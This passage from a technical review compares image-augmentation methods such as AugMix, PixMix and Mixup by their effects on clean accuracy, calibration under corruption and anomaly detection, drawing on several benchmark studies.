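The large gains on CIFAR-10 mostly reflect a weak baseline. Yoo and Yoon's baseline Wide ResNet reached 90.25% after 200 passes, while the same network in *AugMix* reached 94.8% after 100. Yoo and Yoon's network trained with AugMix reached 95.6%, which is 5.35 points above their own baseline but only 0.8 points above the baseline in *AugMix*. The gains on CIFAR-100 may be inflated for the same reason.

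### The flat-minima explanation

Yoo and Yoon ran these experiments to test a theory of why augmentation helps. The theory concerns the loss, the number that training tries to minimise, and how it changes when the network's weights change. Training ends near a minimum, where the loss is low. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss and sharp if they raise it a lot. The argument has three steps:

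1. A small change to an image has the same effect on the network's output as some small change to its weights.
2. If the network has zero loss on every image within a certain distance of a training photograph, it must also keep zero loss when its weights change slightly. Augmentation that fills this neighbourhood with training images therefore leads to a flat minimum.
3. A flatter minimum gives a lower upper limit on the error on new images.

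A network with a single weight illustrates the first step. Suppose the weight is 2, so an input of 3 gives an output of 6. Raising the input to 3.3 gives 6.6, and so does raising the weight to 2.2 while keeping the input at 3. A network that tolerates the first change must therefore tolerate the second.

For the third step, Yoo and Yoon derive this limit:

$$\text{error on new data} < \text{loss on augmented data} + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Div} + \max_k\sqrt{\frac{v_k\log(N/v_k)+\log(M/\delta)}{N}}$$

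Div measures how much the new data differ from the original training data, and $N$ is the number of training samples. The last term comes from dividing the space of possible weights into $M$ regions. The complexity of the networks in region $k$ is $v_k$, and δ is the accepted probability that the limit fails. A flatter minimum allows larger regions, which reduces $M$ and lowers the limit.

The guarantee is weak in practice. The second step assumes that the network fits all the augmented images perfectly. It also compares only the sharpest minima that could result with and without augmentation, rather than the minima that training finds. Yoo and Yoon's measurements on CIFAR-100 imply that the guaranteed flat region in the weights has a radius about 263 times smaller than the neighbourhood that the augmented images must fill. Limits of this kind are also usually far too loose to predict the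 error of a large network.

To test the theory, Yoo and Yoon measured how close augmented images stay to the originals. On CIFAR-100, 9.9% of AugMix's images lay within a distance of 0.5, compared with 0.1% for PixMix and 0.01% for DeepAugment. The PixMix figure is puzzling, since its published algorithm leaves about one image in ten unaltered. On ImageNet, with a threshold raised to suit the larger images, DeepAugment's images were about as close as AugMix's. This matches DeepAugment's failure on CIFAR and its gain in robustness on ImageNet. However, distance alone doesn't show whether the images fill the neighbourhood in every direction, as the theory requires.

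The theory does not explain the clean results on ImageNet. PixMix's loss minimum was at least as flat as the baseline's by all three of the paper's measures, yet PixMix lost 2.62 points of clean accuracy. DeepAugment lost 4.43 points, although its images stayed as close to the originals as AugMix's did.

### Dataset size, network capacity and strength

The limit can't predict accuracy, but it suggests why the same augmentation could help in one setting and harm in another. Augmentation can lower the last term by flattening the minimum, but it can also raise the first term by making the training images harder to fit. Clean accuracy may rise or fall depending on which effect is larger.

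The last term shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training images. ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR, so all else equal, the term would be about five times smaller and augmentation would have less to improve. Intuitively, a network is less likely to memorise a large dataset, so it gains less from artificial variety.

The results for ResNet-18 fit this account. PixMix, DeepAugment and RandAugment all raised its clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet and lowered it on the full ImageNet, with the same number of training passes. Tiny ImageNet also has smaller images and fewer classes, so the amount of data may not be the only cause.

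The two datasets in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that test for changes of camera, place or viewpoint show a similar contrast. On the clothing dataset, which had 48,000 training images, training with stylised images raised the score on ordinary test images by 2.6 points, and DeepAugment raised it by 2.1. Both methods made the network worse on ordinary test images in the shopfront dataset, which had 200,000 training images. The tasks differ too much for this to be strong evidence about dataset size.

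A larger network can fit more varied images, so augmentation is less likely to reduce its clean accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues found that DeepAugment with AugMix raised the clean error of ResNet-50 by 0.3 points but lowered that of ResNeXt-101, which has more than three times as many weights, by 0.6. Patch Gaussian likewise reduced the clean accuracy of ResNet-50 but not that of the larger ResNet-200. PixMix reduced clean accuracy on ResNet-18 and improved it on ResNet-50, although the difference in training length could also explain these results.

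Stronger augmentation also makes the images harder to fit. DeepAugment and AugMix each lowered the clean error of ResNet-50 alone, but together they raised it slightly. Style transfer is the clearest case. In tests by Krumpl and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images classified 60.2% of ordinary photographs correctly. Training on stylised and ordinary images together gave 74.7%, and further training on ordinary images alone raised this to 76.7%, slightly above the baseline's 76.2%. Geirhos and colleagues found that this last step also removed much of the corruption robustness.

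## Effects on calibration

AugMix and PixMix bring a network's confidence closer to its accuracy, modestly on clean images and much more on corrupted ones. Ordinary networks are usually overconfident, so training that raises their accuracy or lowers their confidence can improve calibration. Mixup and NoisyMix, which blend labels as well as images, can lower confidence so much that it falls well below accuracy.

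### Why confidence stays high when accuracy falls

Ovadia and colleagues tested a wide range of methods for estimating uncertainty and found that calibration deteriorated as the test images moved away from the training images. Accuracy falls faster than confidence. Hu and colleagues give figures for an 18-layer ResNet without special augmentation that make this visible. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE:

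| Test images | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 94.7% | 3.3% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 75.4% | 17.6% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 78.0% | 10.1% | 88% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 49.4% | 27.0% | 76% |

On CIFAR-10, corruption lowered accuracy by 19 points but confidence by only about 5.

The training loss helps to explain this. For one image, it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the true class. A network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can lower this loss further just by making its outputs larger, and nothing in training discourages this as long as the answers are right. With two classes, outputs of 2 and 0 give a confidence of 88%, and doubling them to 4 and 0 gives 98%. On a corrupted image, the same weights can still produce large differences between the outputs, but these differences often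 favour the wrong class.

### How augmentation changes confidence

Varied training images probably improve calibration by keeping the network from classifying every training image correctly. The loss is much higher for confident mistakes, rising from 0.7 when the network gives the true class a probability of 50% to 4.6 when it gives 1%. A network that keeps encountering difficult images therefore learns to be less confident when the evidence is weak. If those images resemble the test corruptions, it should also be less confident on corrupted images.

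AugMix's consistency loss directly affects confidence by penalizing differences between the predictions for a photograph and its mixed versions. This usually lowers confidence on the original and raises it on the most altered version.

Two studies with similar baselines allow a rough comparison of calibration with and without this loss, though no single experiment isolates its effect. In *PixMix*, Hendrycks and colleagues trained with AugMix but without the loss on CIFAR-100, and measured an RMS calibration error of 12.5% on clean images and 18.8% on corrupted ones. With the loss, Soklaski and colleagues measured 7.4% and 13.8%. Soklaski and colleagues used a narrower network, so the loss may not account for the whole difference.

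Mixup changes the training target as well as the image. For a blend of 70% dog and 30% cat, the loss is lowest when the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.7. In Mixup's usual CIFAR setting, every mixing share is equally likely, so the larger share averages 75%. Training therefore rarely rewards near-certain predictions, which may also make the network less confident on ordinary photographs of one object.

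PixMix and AugMix never blend labels, so any caution has to come from the network's failure to fit the altered images.

### Results on clean and corrupted images

The table gives RMS calibration errors, with the baseline first. The *AugMix* rows are averages over four kinds of network, and the AugMix result reported in *PixMix* is for training without the consistency loss.

| Dataset | Method | Clean images | Corrupted images | Source |
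|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AugMix | 5.7% → 3.6% | 23.0% → 8.5% | *AugMix* |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixup | 5.7% → 13.9% | 23.0% → 11.4% | *AugMix* |
| CIFAR-10 | AugMix | 7.4% → 3.6% | 23.6% → 7.6% | Soklaski and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | AugMix | 15.9% → 7.4% | 33.7% → 13.8% | Soklaski and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | PixMix | 6.4% → 2.6% | 22.7% → 3.7% | *PixMix* |
| CIFAR-100 | PixMix | 14.6% → 7.0% | 31.2% → 8.1% | *PixMix* |
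| ImageNet | AugMix | 5.6% → 4.5% | 12.0% → 9.2% | *PixMix* |
| ImageNet | PixMix | 5.6% → 3.6% | 12.0% → 6.3% | *PixMix* |
| ImageNet | Mixup | 5.6% → 5.8% | 12.0% → 7.3% | *PixMix* |

The augmentations substantially and consistently improve calibration on corrupted images. AugMix improved calibration on CIFAR-10-C for all four networks in the original experiment, and Soklaski and colleagues reproduced the result with four random initialisations. PixMix's calibration error rose much more slowly than the baseline's as the corruptions became more severe.

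The clean results vary more between networks. AugMix lowered the calibration error of the All Convolutional Network from 5.4% to 2.2%, but left ResNeXt's at 3.0%. Some of the remaining error may be sampling noise, because each bin has only 100 predictions and the share of correct answers differs from the confidence by chance. Even a perfectly calibrated network with a clean error of 5% could have a measured calibration error of up to about 2.2% from this noise.

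A single calibration figure can mislead. Mixup halved the baseline's calibration error on CIFAR-10-C but more than doubled it on clean images, where it worsened calibration for all four networks. If Mixup lowers confidence on all images, it would reduce overconfidence on corrupted images but make a network that is well calibrated on clean images underconfident.

Mixup is even worse calibrated on ImageNet-R, where its RMS calibration error was 44.6%, compared with 43.5% for CutMix, 19.7% for the baseline and 11.0% for PixMix. Mixup's benefit on corruptions therefore doesn't extend to every kind of image change, though these figures don't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

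### Clean calibration in the 56-model study

Krumpl and colleagues also measured clean ECE for their 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.2% | 3.6% |
| PixMix, 90 passes | 77.4% | 1.5% |
| PixMix, 180 passes | 78.2% | 2.2% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 1.9% |
| DeepAugment | 76.8% | 2.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.9% | 2.8% |
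| PRIME | 77.0% | 2.8% |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 74.7% | 1.9% |
| The same, then ordinary images alone | 76.7% | 4.8% |
| NoisyMix | 77.1% | 12.9% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 18.8% |
| Mixup | 77.6% | 20.4% |

AugMix, PixMix, DeepAugment and PRIME were all better calibrated than the baseline, whereas the three methods that blend labels did far worse. Accuracy does not explain this pattern. Mixup and AugMix were equally accurate, but Mixup's ECE was about eleven times as high. Training on stylised and ordinary images together lowered accuracy and improved calibration, and further training on ordinary images alone reversed both effects.

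Mixup's poor result here is hard to reconcile with its 5.8% RMS calibration error in *PixMix*. RMS error can't be lower than ECE on the same bins, so the two Mixup networks must differ greatly. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained network, which may have kept much of its original confidence. How much Mixup harms clean calibration evidently depends on the training recipe.

### How much of the gain comes from lower error

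An overconfident network can become better calibrated just by becoming more accurate, with no change in its confidence. If its average confidence is 90% and its accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, the average gap shrinks from 20 points to 5. We can check whether higher accuracy explains an improvement by comparing the fall in calibration error with the fall in classification error, though the comparison is rough because RMS calibration error gives extra weight to large gaps. For ImageNet-C, the table converts the fall in mCE to plain classification error using the ratio of the two for an ordinary ResNet-50.

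| Method and test | Fall in classification error (points) | Fall in RMS calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix, CIFAR-10-C | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| PixMix, ImageNet-C | about 10 | 5.7 |
| PixMix, ImageNet-C-bar | 16.7 | 14.9 |
| PixMix, CIFAR-10-C | 16.9 | 19.0 |
| PixMix, CIFAR-100-C | 19.5 | 23.1 |
| Outlier Exposure, CIFAR-10-C | 1.3 | 9.7 |
| Mixup, CIFAR-100-C | 2.0 | 18.2 |

Lower classification error could account for all of AugMix's calibration gain on CIFAR-10-C and for PixMix's gains on both ImageNet tests. On the CIFAR tests, PixMix's calibration improved by 2 to 4 points more than its accuracy, which suggests that the network's confidence also fell somewhat.

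Mixup is very different from Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about a separate set of unrelated photographs. Both methods greatly improved calibration on corrupted images but barely improved accuracy, so they must have worked mainly by lowering confidence.

Networks with nearly equal corruption error can have quite different calibration. In *PixMix*, training with speckle noise and training with Mixup both gave an mCE of 72.7% on ImageNet-C, but the RMS calibration error was 11.6% with speckle noise and 7.3% with Mixup. PixMix and EDSR, one of DeepAugment's two distorting networks, had mCEs within half a point of each other, but their calibration errors were 6.3% and 8.4%.

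PixMix's variants differ even more in calibration. On CIFAR-100-C, a version that blended in only fractals and ready-made feature visualisations had a classification error of 31.1% and a calibration error of 6.0%. A version that used visualisations of the network's own units, produced during training, had almost the same classification error, 31.4%, but a calibration error of 12.7%. Mixing a photograph only with altered copies of itself gave a calibration error of 15.5%, compared with 8.1% for the full method. The mixing set thus improved calibration more than accuracy, lowering calibration error by 7.4 points and classification error by 3.6 points.

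Soklaski and colleagues found that adding the four operations that AugMix leaves out slightly lowered classification error on CIFAR-100-C but raised calibration error from 13.8% to 14.5%.

On clean images, lower error explains much less of the improvement in calibration. AugMix reduced average clean error on CIFAR-10 by only 0.3 points but calibration error by 2.1 points. The All Convolutional Network became less accurate and still had the largest calibration gain of the four networks. On ImageNet, extra training may have contributed to PixMix's calibration gain, as it probably did for clean accuracy. AutoAugment matched PixMix's clean calibration error of 3.6%, and Cutout had 3.8%. Extra training is not enough by itself, though, because Mixup and CutMix were slightly worse calibrated than the baseline in the same comparison.

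### Whether temperature scaling would do as well

Temperature scaling changes a trained network's confidence with much less computation than training with augmentations. It divides the network's logits by a single constant, the temperature. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The predicted classes stay the same, so temperature scaling can't reduce classification error.

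As Ovadia and colleagues found, this correction doesn't keep a network calibrated under corruption. An example with two classes shows why one temperature may not suit both clean and corrupted images. The network's two outputs differ by 3 on clean images and by 2.5 on corrupted ones:

| Temperature | Confidence on clean images (90% correct) | Confidence on corrupted images (65% correct) |
|---|---|---|
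| 1 (no scaling) | 95% | 92% |
| 1.37, fitted to clean images | 90% | 86% |
| 4.04, fitted to corrupted images | 68% | 65% |

A single temperature can't improve calibration much when the size of the correction depends on how corrupted the image is. Fitting the temperature to clean images leaves the network overconfident by 21 points on corrupted ones, while fitting it to corrupted images makes the network underconfident by 22 points on clean ones.

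AugMix and PixMix improve calibration on clean CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images by only a few points, and temperature scaling could probably match most of that gain. It is unlikely to match their gains on corrupted images. Neither method's original paper compares it with a temperature-scaled baseline on the same corruptions, and that comparison would be the most useful missing experiment.

Augmentation and temperature scaling can work together. AugMix reduced the difference between calibration error on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images from about 17 points to 5, so a single temperature would fit both better.

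### When augmentation makes a network underconfident

Hu and colleagues measured NoisyMix's ECE on CIFAR-10 at 20.2% on clean images and 20.8% on corrupted ones, worse than the baseline's 3.3% and 17.6%. The NoisyMix network was still very accurate, at 95.6% on clean images and 91.5% on corrupted ones.

These figures show that NoisyMix was underconfident. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the network's classification error, which was 4.4% on clean images. At least 15.8 points of the ECE must therefore have come from bins where accuracy exceeded confidence. The average confidence was at most about 84%, so a user who sent every prediction below 90% confidence to a person for checking would probably waste a lot of that person's time on correct predictions.

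Ensembles can make underconfidence worse. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, and its confidence can't be higher than the average confidence of its members. If three networks give "dog" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the ensemble gives 0.7. Averaging usually improves the calibration of ordinary networks, since it lowers their confidence and often raises their accuracy. But if a method has already made the members underconfident, averaging widens the gap between confidence and accuracy.

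Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) found in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* that ensembles and Mixup each improved calibration alone but could harm it together, because both lower confidence. To correct this, they compared the network's confidence with its accuracy for each class on held-out images after every pass through the training data, then applied Mixup only to the classes on which the network was overconfident. Combining ensembles with this adjusted Mixup gave better accuracy and calibration than either technique alone.

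Their explanation applies to augmentations that soften labels, so it doesn't imply that every augmentation conflicts with ensembles. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks and colleagues found that calibration error on ImageNet-C stayed steady when they combined ensembles with AugMix, even as classification error rose.

Some label blending can help if the network is still overconfident. Hendrycks and colleagues report in *PixMix* that adding CutMix to PixMix on CIFAR-100 lowered the RMS calibration error from 7.0% to 4.4% on clean images and from 8.1% to 6.0% on corrupted ones.

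### Repairing NoisyMix

Hu and colleagues tried to repair NoisyMix with distributionally robust optimisation. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data. Robust training minimises the worst average loss over all datasets within a set distance of the training data. Finding that worst dataset is difficult, so they used an approximation:

$$R(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i+\rho\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\nabla_x\ell_i\rVert^{q}\right)^{1/q}$$

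Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on training example $i$, and $\nabla_x\ell_i$ measures how quickly that loss changes when the pixels change. The constant ρ sets the penalty's strength, and $q$ determines how much the largest values count. The penalty favours networks whose loss changes little when an image changes slightly.

| Test images | ECE, NoisyMix | ECE with robust training | Change in accuracy (points) |
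|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 20.2% | 8.5% | +0.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20.8% | 7.8% | +0.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 21.9% | 13.0% | −0.1 |

Robust training more than halved calibration error on CIFAR-10 without reducing accuracy. It helped a Wide ResNet less, lowering its ECE on CIFAR-10-C from 11.0% to 6.5%. Networks trained with Mixup also improved.

The reason the penalty works is less clear. Hu and colleagues prove a bound on the robust loss but not on calibration error. ECE on CIFAR-10-C also stayed between 7.0% and 7.9% while ρ varied by a factor of 50, although a weaker penalty would be expected to have a weaker effect. They used one random seed, and the same nominal setting gave 7.6% in one experiment and 10.7% in another. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but the improvement over plain NoisyMix is much larger.

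Weaker mixing is a simpler repair. Changing one parameter, from 1.0 to 0.2, makes most blends consist almost entirely of one photograph and raises the average larger share from 75% to 90%. Hu and colleagues tested this without the robust penalty:

| Test images | Accuracy, strong → weak mixing | ECE, strong → weak mixing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 91.5% → 91.5% | 21.2% → 4.2% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 79.6% → 76.7% | 23.6% → 5.0% |
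| CIFAR-100-C | 71.3% → 69.0% | 21.7% → 4.1% |

On CIFAR-10-C, weaker mixing gave better calibration than robust training did without lowering accuracy, so the trade-off that Hu and colleagues describe between robustness and calibration is avoidable there. On CIFAR-100, weaker mixing lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points, so the trade-off remains, and robust training may be the better choice for users who need that accuracy.

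A temperature below 1 might also work for NoisyMix, because its ECE is about the same on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Hu and colleagues don't report that comparison, and they cite earlier work that found such corrections have limits on networks trained with Mixup.

### Traffic signs in snow and rain

The calibration gains on CIFAR-C and ImageNet-C don't guarantee gains in other settings. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, trained a small network to recognise 14 classes of traffic sign and tested it on signs with five levels of snow and rain. They compared ordinary training and AugMix with methods that use a generative network to add realistic weather to training images. The results at the highest severity are averages over five training runs:

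| Training | Snow, accuracy | Snow, ECE | Rain, accuracy | Rain, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | below 70% | above 30% | 57.9% | above 30% |
| AugMix | about 55% | 32% | 29.7% | 54.6% |
| Generated weather, chosen to raise the loss | 75.8% | about 20% | 62.8% | 20.6% |

In heavy rain, the network trained with AugMix was roughly half as accurate as the one trained ordinarily, and its calibration was far worse. It misclassified seven in ten signs, yet its average confidence was about 84% if it was overconfident in every confidence bin. In snow, the two networks were about equally poorly calibrated.

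Martínez-Martínez and colleagues left out AugMix's consistency loss, and their classifier had only four layers, two of them convolutional. Such a small network may have lacked the capacity to learn from AugMix's varied images, but they didn't test a larger one. The comparison with generated weather also favours the generative methods, because their generator had learned the relevant kind of variation from data and AugMix had not.

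Soklaski and colleagues found a similar failure with the full AugMix method and a larger network. When they added single waves to CIFAR-10 images, AugMix halved the baseline's RMS calibration error averaged over all waves, from 38% to 19%, but lowered the worst-case error only from 86% to 73%. Adding random waves to the AugMix training lowered the worst-case error to 11%. An augmented network's calibration, like its accuracy, can fail badly on changes that its training images did not prepare it for.

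## Effects on anomaly detection

Corruption-robustness augmentations have no consistent effect on anomaly detection. PixMix raised AUROC by 5 to 12 points in the paper that introduced it, but much of this improvement may come from easy anomalies such as random noise. Gains were smaller on later benchmarks that used photographs of unfamiliar things. Some scores fell, and results depended heavily on the detector.

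### Why robustness and detection might conflict

Training on altered photographs with their original labels teaches a network to make confident predictions even when an image looks strange. This helps it recognize a dog in fog, but if it also becomes confident about images that belong to none of its classes, an anomaly detector that flags low-confidence predictions will miss them.

Suppose an anomaly detector treats low confidence as a sign of an anomaly, and the network has a confidence of 0.90 on a clear photograph of a dog, 0.50 on a foggy one and 0.60 on a picture of a kitchen, which is the anomaly. The detector ranks the foggy dog as more anomalous than the kitchen, so the AUROC is 50%. If augmentation raises the confidence on the foggy dog to 0.75 and leaves the others unchanged, the AUROC rises to 100%. If it also raises the confidence on the kitchen to 0.95, the AUROC falls to 0%,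 although the network may now classify both dogs correctly.

Chun, Oh and colleagues (2019) tested Mixup, CutMix, Cutout, Gaussian noise training and other regularisation methods, which discourage a network from fitting its training images too closely. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the results showed that these methods could improve accuracy on CIFAR-10-C while weakening anomaly detection.

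Hendrycks and colleagues expected PixMix to have the same problem, because its loss treats the altered images as normal members of their classes, but to their surprise it made anomalies easier to detect. One possible reason is that PixMix blends the same fractals into photographs of every class, so a fractal is no evidence for any particular class. A network that has learned this may classify an image of only such patterns with little confidence.

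### Results from the PixMix experiments

The table gives AUROC averaged over each study's anomaly sets. The first seven rows and PixMix use no anomalies in training:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 91.9% | 77.7% | 79.7% |
| Cutout | 91.4% | 74.3% | 81.7% |
| Mixup | 88.2% | 71.7% | 72.2% |
| CutMix | 92.0% | 74.4% | 78.4% |
| AutoAugment | 93.2% | 80.4% | 84.4% |
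| AugMix without its loss | 89.2% | 84.9% | 84.2% |
| Stylised images | not tested | not tested | 84.8% |
| PixMix | 97.0% | 89.3% | 85.7% |
| Outlier Exposure | 98.4% | 90.3% | not tested |

AugMix worsened anomaly detection on CIFAR-10 and improved it on CIFAR-100, although it made the network much more robust on both. The decline on CIFAR-10 looks worse when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which fell from 70.9% to 61.5%. AutoAugment and PixMix raised AUROC on all three datasets, and Mixup lowered it.

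PixMix's lead is large on CIFAR but small on ImageNet, where stylised images, AutoAugment and AugMix came within 1.5 points of it. The 90 extra training passes may explain part of the ImageNet gains, since even Cutout gained two points there.

Augmentation can also make a network much more robust while worsening its anomaly detection. EDSR, one of DeepAugment's two networks, slightly outperformed PixMix on ImageNet-C, but its AUROC was 71.7%, 8 points below the baseline and 14 below PixMix. Noise2Net, the untrained distorting network, was less robust than EDSR but reached an AUROC of 84.8%. Speckle noise left the AUROC unchanged at 79.7%, and adversarial noise training raised it to 80.9%. These results don't show why EDSR did so badly, and they cover only one of DeepAugment's two networks.

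### Comparison with Outlier Exposure

Outlier Exposure adds an extra loss to ordinary training, which rewards equal probabilities for all classes on pictures from outside the known classes. With $K$ classes and predicted probabilities $p_k$, this loss is

$$L_{\text{outlier}}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k$$

With ten classes, the loss is lowest, at ln 10 (about 2.30), when each class has a probability of 0.1. It rises to about 4.15 when one class has a probability of 0.91 and the others have 0.01 each.

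For CIFAR, Outlier Exposure used 300,000 photographs from the web as training anomalies, which Hendrycks and colleagues kept separate from the test anomalies. It detected anomalies slightly better than PixMix but barely improved accuracy on corrupted images. PixMix improved both anomaly detection and accuracy on corrupted images, and it needed no examples of anomalies.

When PixMix blended 300,000 photographs into CIFAR-100 training images, the AUROC for anomaly detection was 86.2%, compared with 90.3% when Outlier Exposure used the same photographs as anomalies, which belong to no class. Using the photographs as anomalies therefore seems to help detection more than mixing them into labelled images.

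PixMix gets most of its gain in anomaly detection without its mixing set, as it does for corruption robustness. Blending photographs only with altered copies of themselves gave an AUROC of 86.5%, 8.8 points above the baseline, and the full mixing set added another 2.8 points. Adding FractalDB's fractals to the copies lowered the AUROC to 82.5% but barely changed the error on corrupted images, so the best pictures for robustness are not always the best for detection.

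### Where PixMix's gain lies

An average over several anomaly sets can hide large differences between them. Hendrycks and colleagues give separate results for a scene-recognition network, a ResNet-18 already trained on the 365 scene categories of the Places365 dataset. They trained it for ten more passes with either PixMix or Outlier Exposure:

| Anomalies | Baseline | Outlier Exposure | PixMix |
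|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 72.2% | 93.5% | 100.0% |
| Random black-and-white-type noise | 47.7% | 90.2% | 100.0% |
| Computer-generated blobs | 41.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Close-ups of textures | 66.6% | 91.4% | 80.3% |
| House numbers | 96.6% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet photographs | 63.0% | 86.5% | 71.5% |
| 69 unseen scene categories | 61.5% | 63.1% | 62.3% |
| Average | 64.2% | 89.2% | 87.6% |

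The first three sets account for 84% of PixMix's gain in average AUROC. Noise and blobs contain no scene, and a network trained on images full of overlaid patterns may reject them easily. On the other four sets, PixMix raised the average AUROC from 71.9% to 78.4%, while Outlier Exposure raised it to about 85%. PixMix's near tie with Outlier Exposure therefore depends on the artificial anomalies.

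The unseen scenes are the most realistic test, because a scene classifier will often be given images of places outside its categories. Neither method improved AUROC much on these scenes, but PixMix raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 23.4% to 31.3%, compared with 24.9% for Outlier Exposure, so the images ranked as most anomalous included more true anomalies.

The ImageNet results in the previous table are averages over a similar mixture of artificial and natural sets. The table doesn't give separate figures for each set, so it doesn't show how much PixMix helps an ImageNet classifier detect unfamiliar objects.

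### Semantically close anomalies in OpenOOD

In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a common platform for testing 35 methods and divided the anomalies into near and far sets. Near anomalies differ from normal images mainly in what they show, whereas far anomalies also differ in style. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near sets are objects from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, while the far sets include handwritten digits and textures. The researchers removed 1,207 Tiny ImageNet pictures that belonged to CIFAR-10 classes.

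Yang and colleagues reported that simple preprocessing methods could achieve the best scores, and that extra training data did not seem necessary. However, their training and test anomalies shared some categories, which made the test too easy for methods that train on anomalies. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) removed this overlap. Outlier Exposure, which trains on anomalies, still raised the AUROC on near anomalies from 88.0% to 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.3% to 88.3% on CIFAR-100. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it raised the AUROC by only 1.5 points on near anomalies and lowered it by 1.1 points on far ones.

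For the full ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues used two near sets. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and NINCO has 5,879 images that people selected by hand. The far sets are photographs of plants and animals, textures, and varied photographs from the Open Images collection. The researchers compared the simple confidence detector with stronger ones such as ASH, which removes some of a hidden layer's values and rescales others before it computes a score. All networks are ResNet-50s:

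| Training | Confidence, near | Confidence, far | ASH, near | ASH, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.0% | 85.2% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 86.7% | 82.2% | 96.1% |
| DeepAugment | 76.7% | 86.3% | 79.1% | 93.9% |
| PixMix | 76.9% | 85.6% | 78.9% | 92.2% |
| Stylised images | 75.8% | 85.7% | 78.2% | 94.9% |

With the confidence detector, PixMix raised AUROC by less than one point on both near and far anomalies, compared with six points in the paper that introduced it. AugMix did best in every column, and combining it with the ASH detector gave a four-point gain on near anomalies. But changing the detector can matter far more than changing the training. On far anomalies, replacing confidence with ASH raised the baseline's AUROC by more than ten points, while no augmentation raised it by more than 1.5 points with either detector.

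Zhang and colleagues concluded that augmentation often helps detection, but their results on the 200-class subset are less favourable. With the confidence detector, AugMix gained less than a point on both near and far anomalies, DeepAugment lost one to two points on both, and PixMix lost 1.2 points on near anomalies and stayed level on far ones. They trained their own networks for this subset and averaged three runs. For the full ImageNet, they used published networks where possible, so differences in training length may have contributed to the gains there.

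Standard tests use only clean photographs as the normal images, so a detector could score well and still flag every photograph of a dog in fog as an anomaly. Zhang and colleagues therefore included a second test, called full-spectrum detection. Its normal images also include 10,000 corrupted pictures from ImageNet-C, the renditions in ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of photographs of the same classes. The anomalies stay the same.

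This test directly measures whether a network can stay confident on altered images of known objects and become less confident on unknown ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the test was difficult for all current detectors but that augmentation also helped on it. Training on altered images may help by raising confidence more on corrupted images of known objects, such as dogs, than on images of unknown ones, such as kitchens.

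### Fifty-six networks and 21 detectors

Krumpl and colleagues investigated how training affects detection while keeping the architecture and dataset fixed. They took 56 ResNet-50 networks trained only on ImageNet, none of them designed for anomaly detection. The networks differed in their training, which included augmentation, adversarial training, learning features without labels, and modern recipes for high accuracy. Each of 21 detectors then scored eight anomaly sets in four groups:

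- near: SSB-hard and NINCO
- far: plants and animals, textures, and Open Images photographs
- extreme: handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing
- synthetic: artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor failures

Many detectors have settings that their inventors tuned on an ordinary ResNet-50. To avoid favouring that network, Krumpl and colleagues retuned these settings for each network, using separate validation images.

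More accurate classifiers were better at detecting anomalies only up to the baseline's accuracy of about 76%, although many researchers had assumed that the relationship was general. Among networks at or below that level, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Among more accurate networks it was −0.08, a very slight decline. Over all the networks it was only 0.04, because the two trends largely cancelled out.

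Neither trend is strong evidence about AugMix or PixMix in particular. Adversarially trained networks, which had low accuracy and poor detection, produced most of the rise. The most accurate network used a recipe that combines Mixup, CutMix and several other techniques, and its average AUROC was 74.3%, almost 15 points below the baseline's. Among the augmented networks, accuracy and detection were not significantly correlated.

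Krumpl and colleagues measured these averages over all detectors and anomaly sets:

| Training | Average AUROC | Change from baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 89.1% | |
| AugMix | 89.7% | +0.7 |
| PRIME | 88.6% | −0.4 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 88.6% | −0.5 |
| PixMix, 90 passes | 88.1% | −1.0 |
| DeepAugment | 88.0% | −1.0 |
| PixMix, 180 passes | 87.3% | −1.8 |
| NoisyMix | 86.4% | −2.7 |
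| Mixup | 84.1% | −4.9 |
| CutMix | 79.7% | −9.4 |

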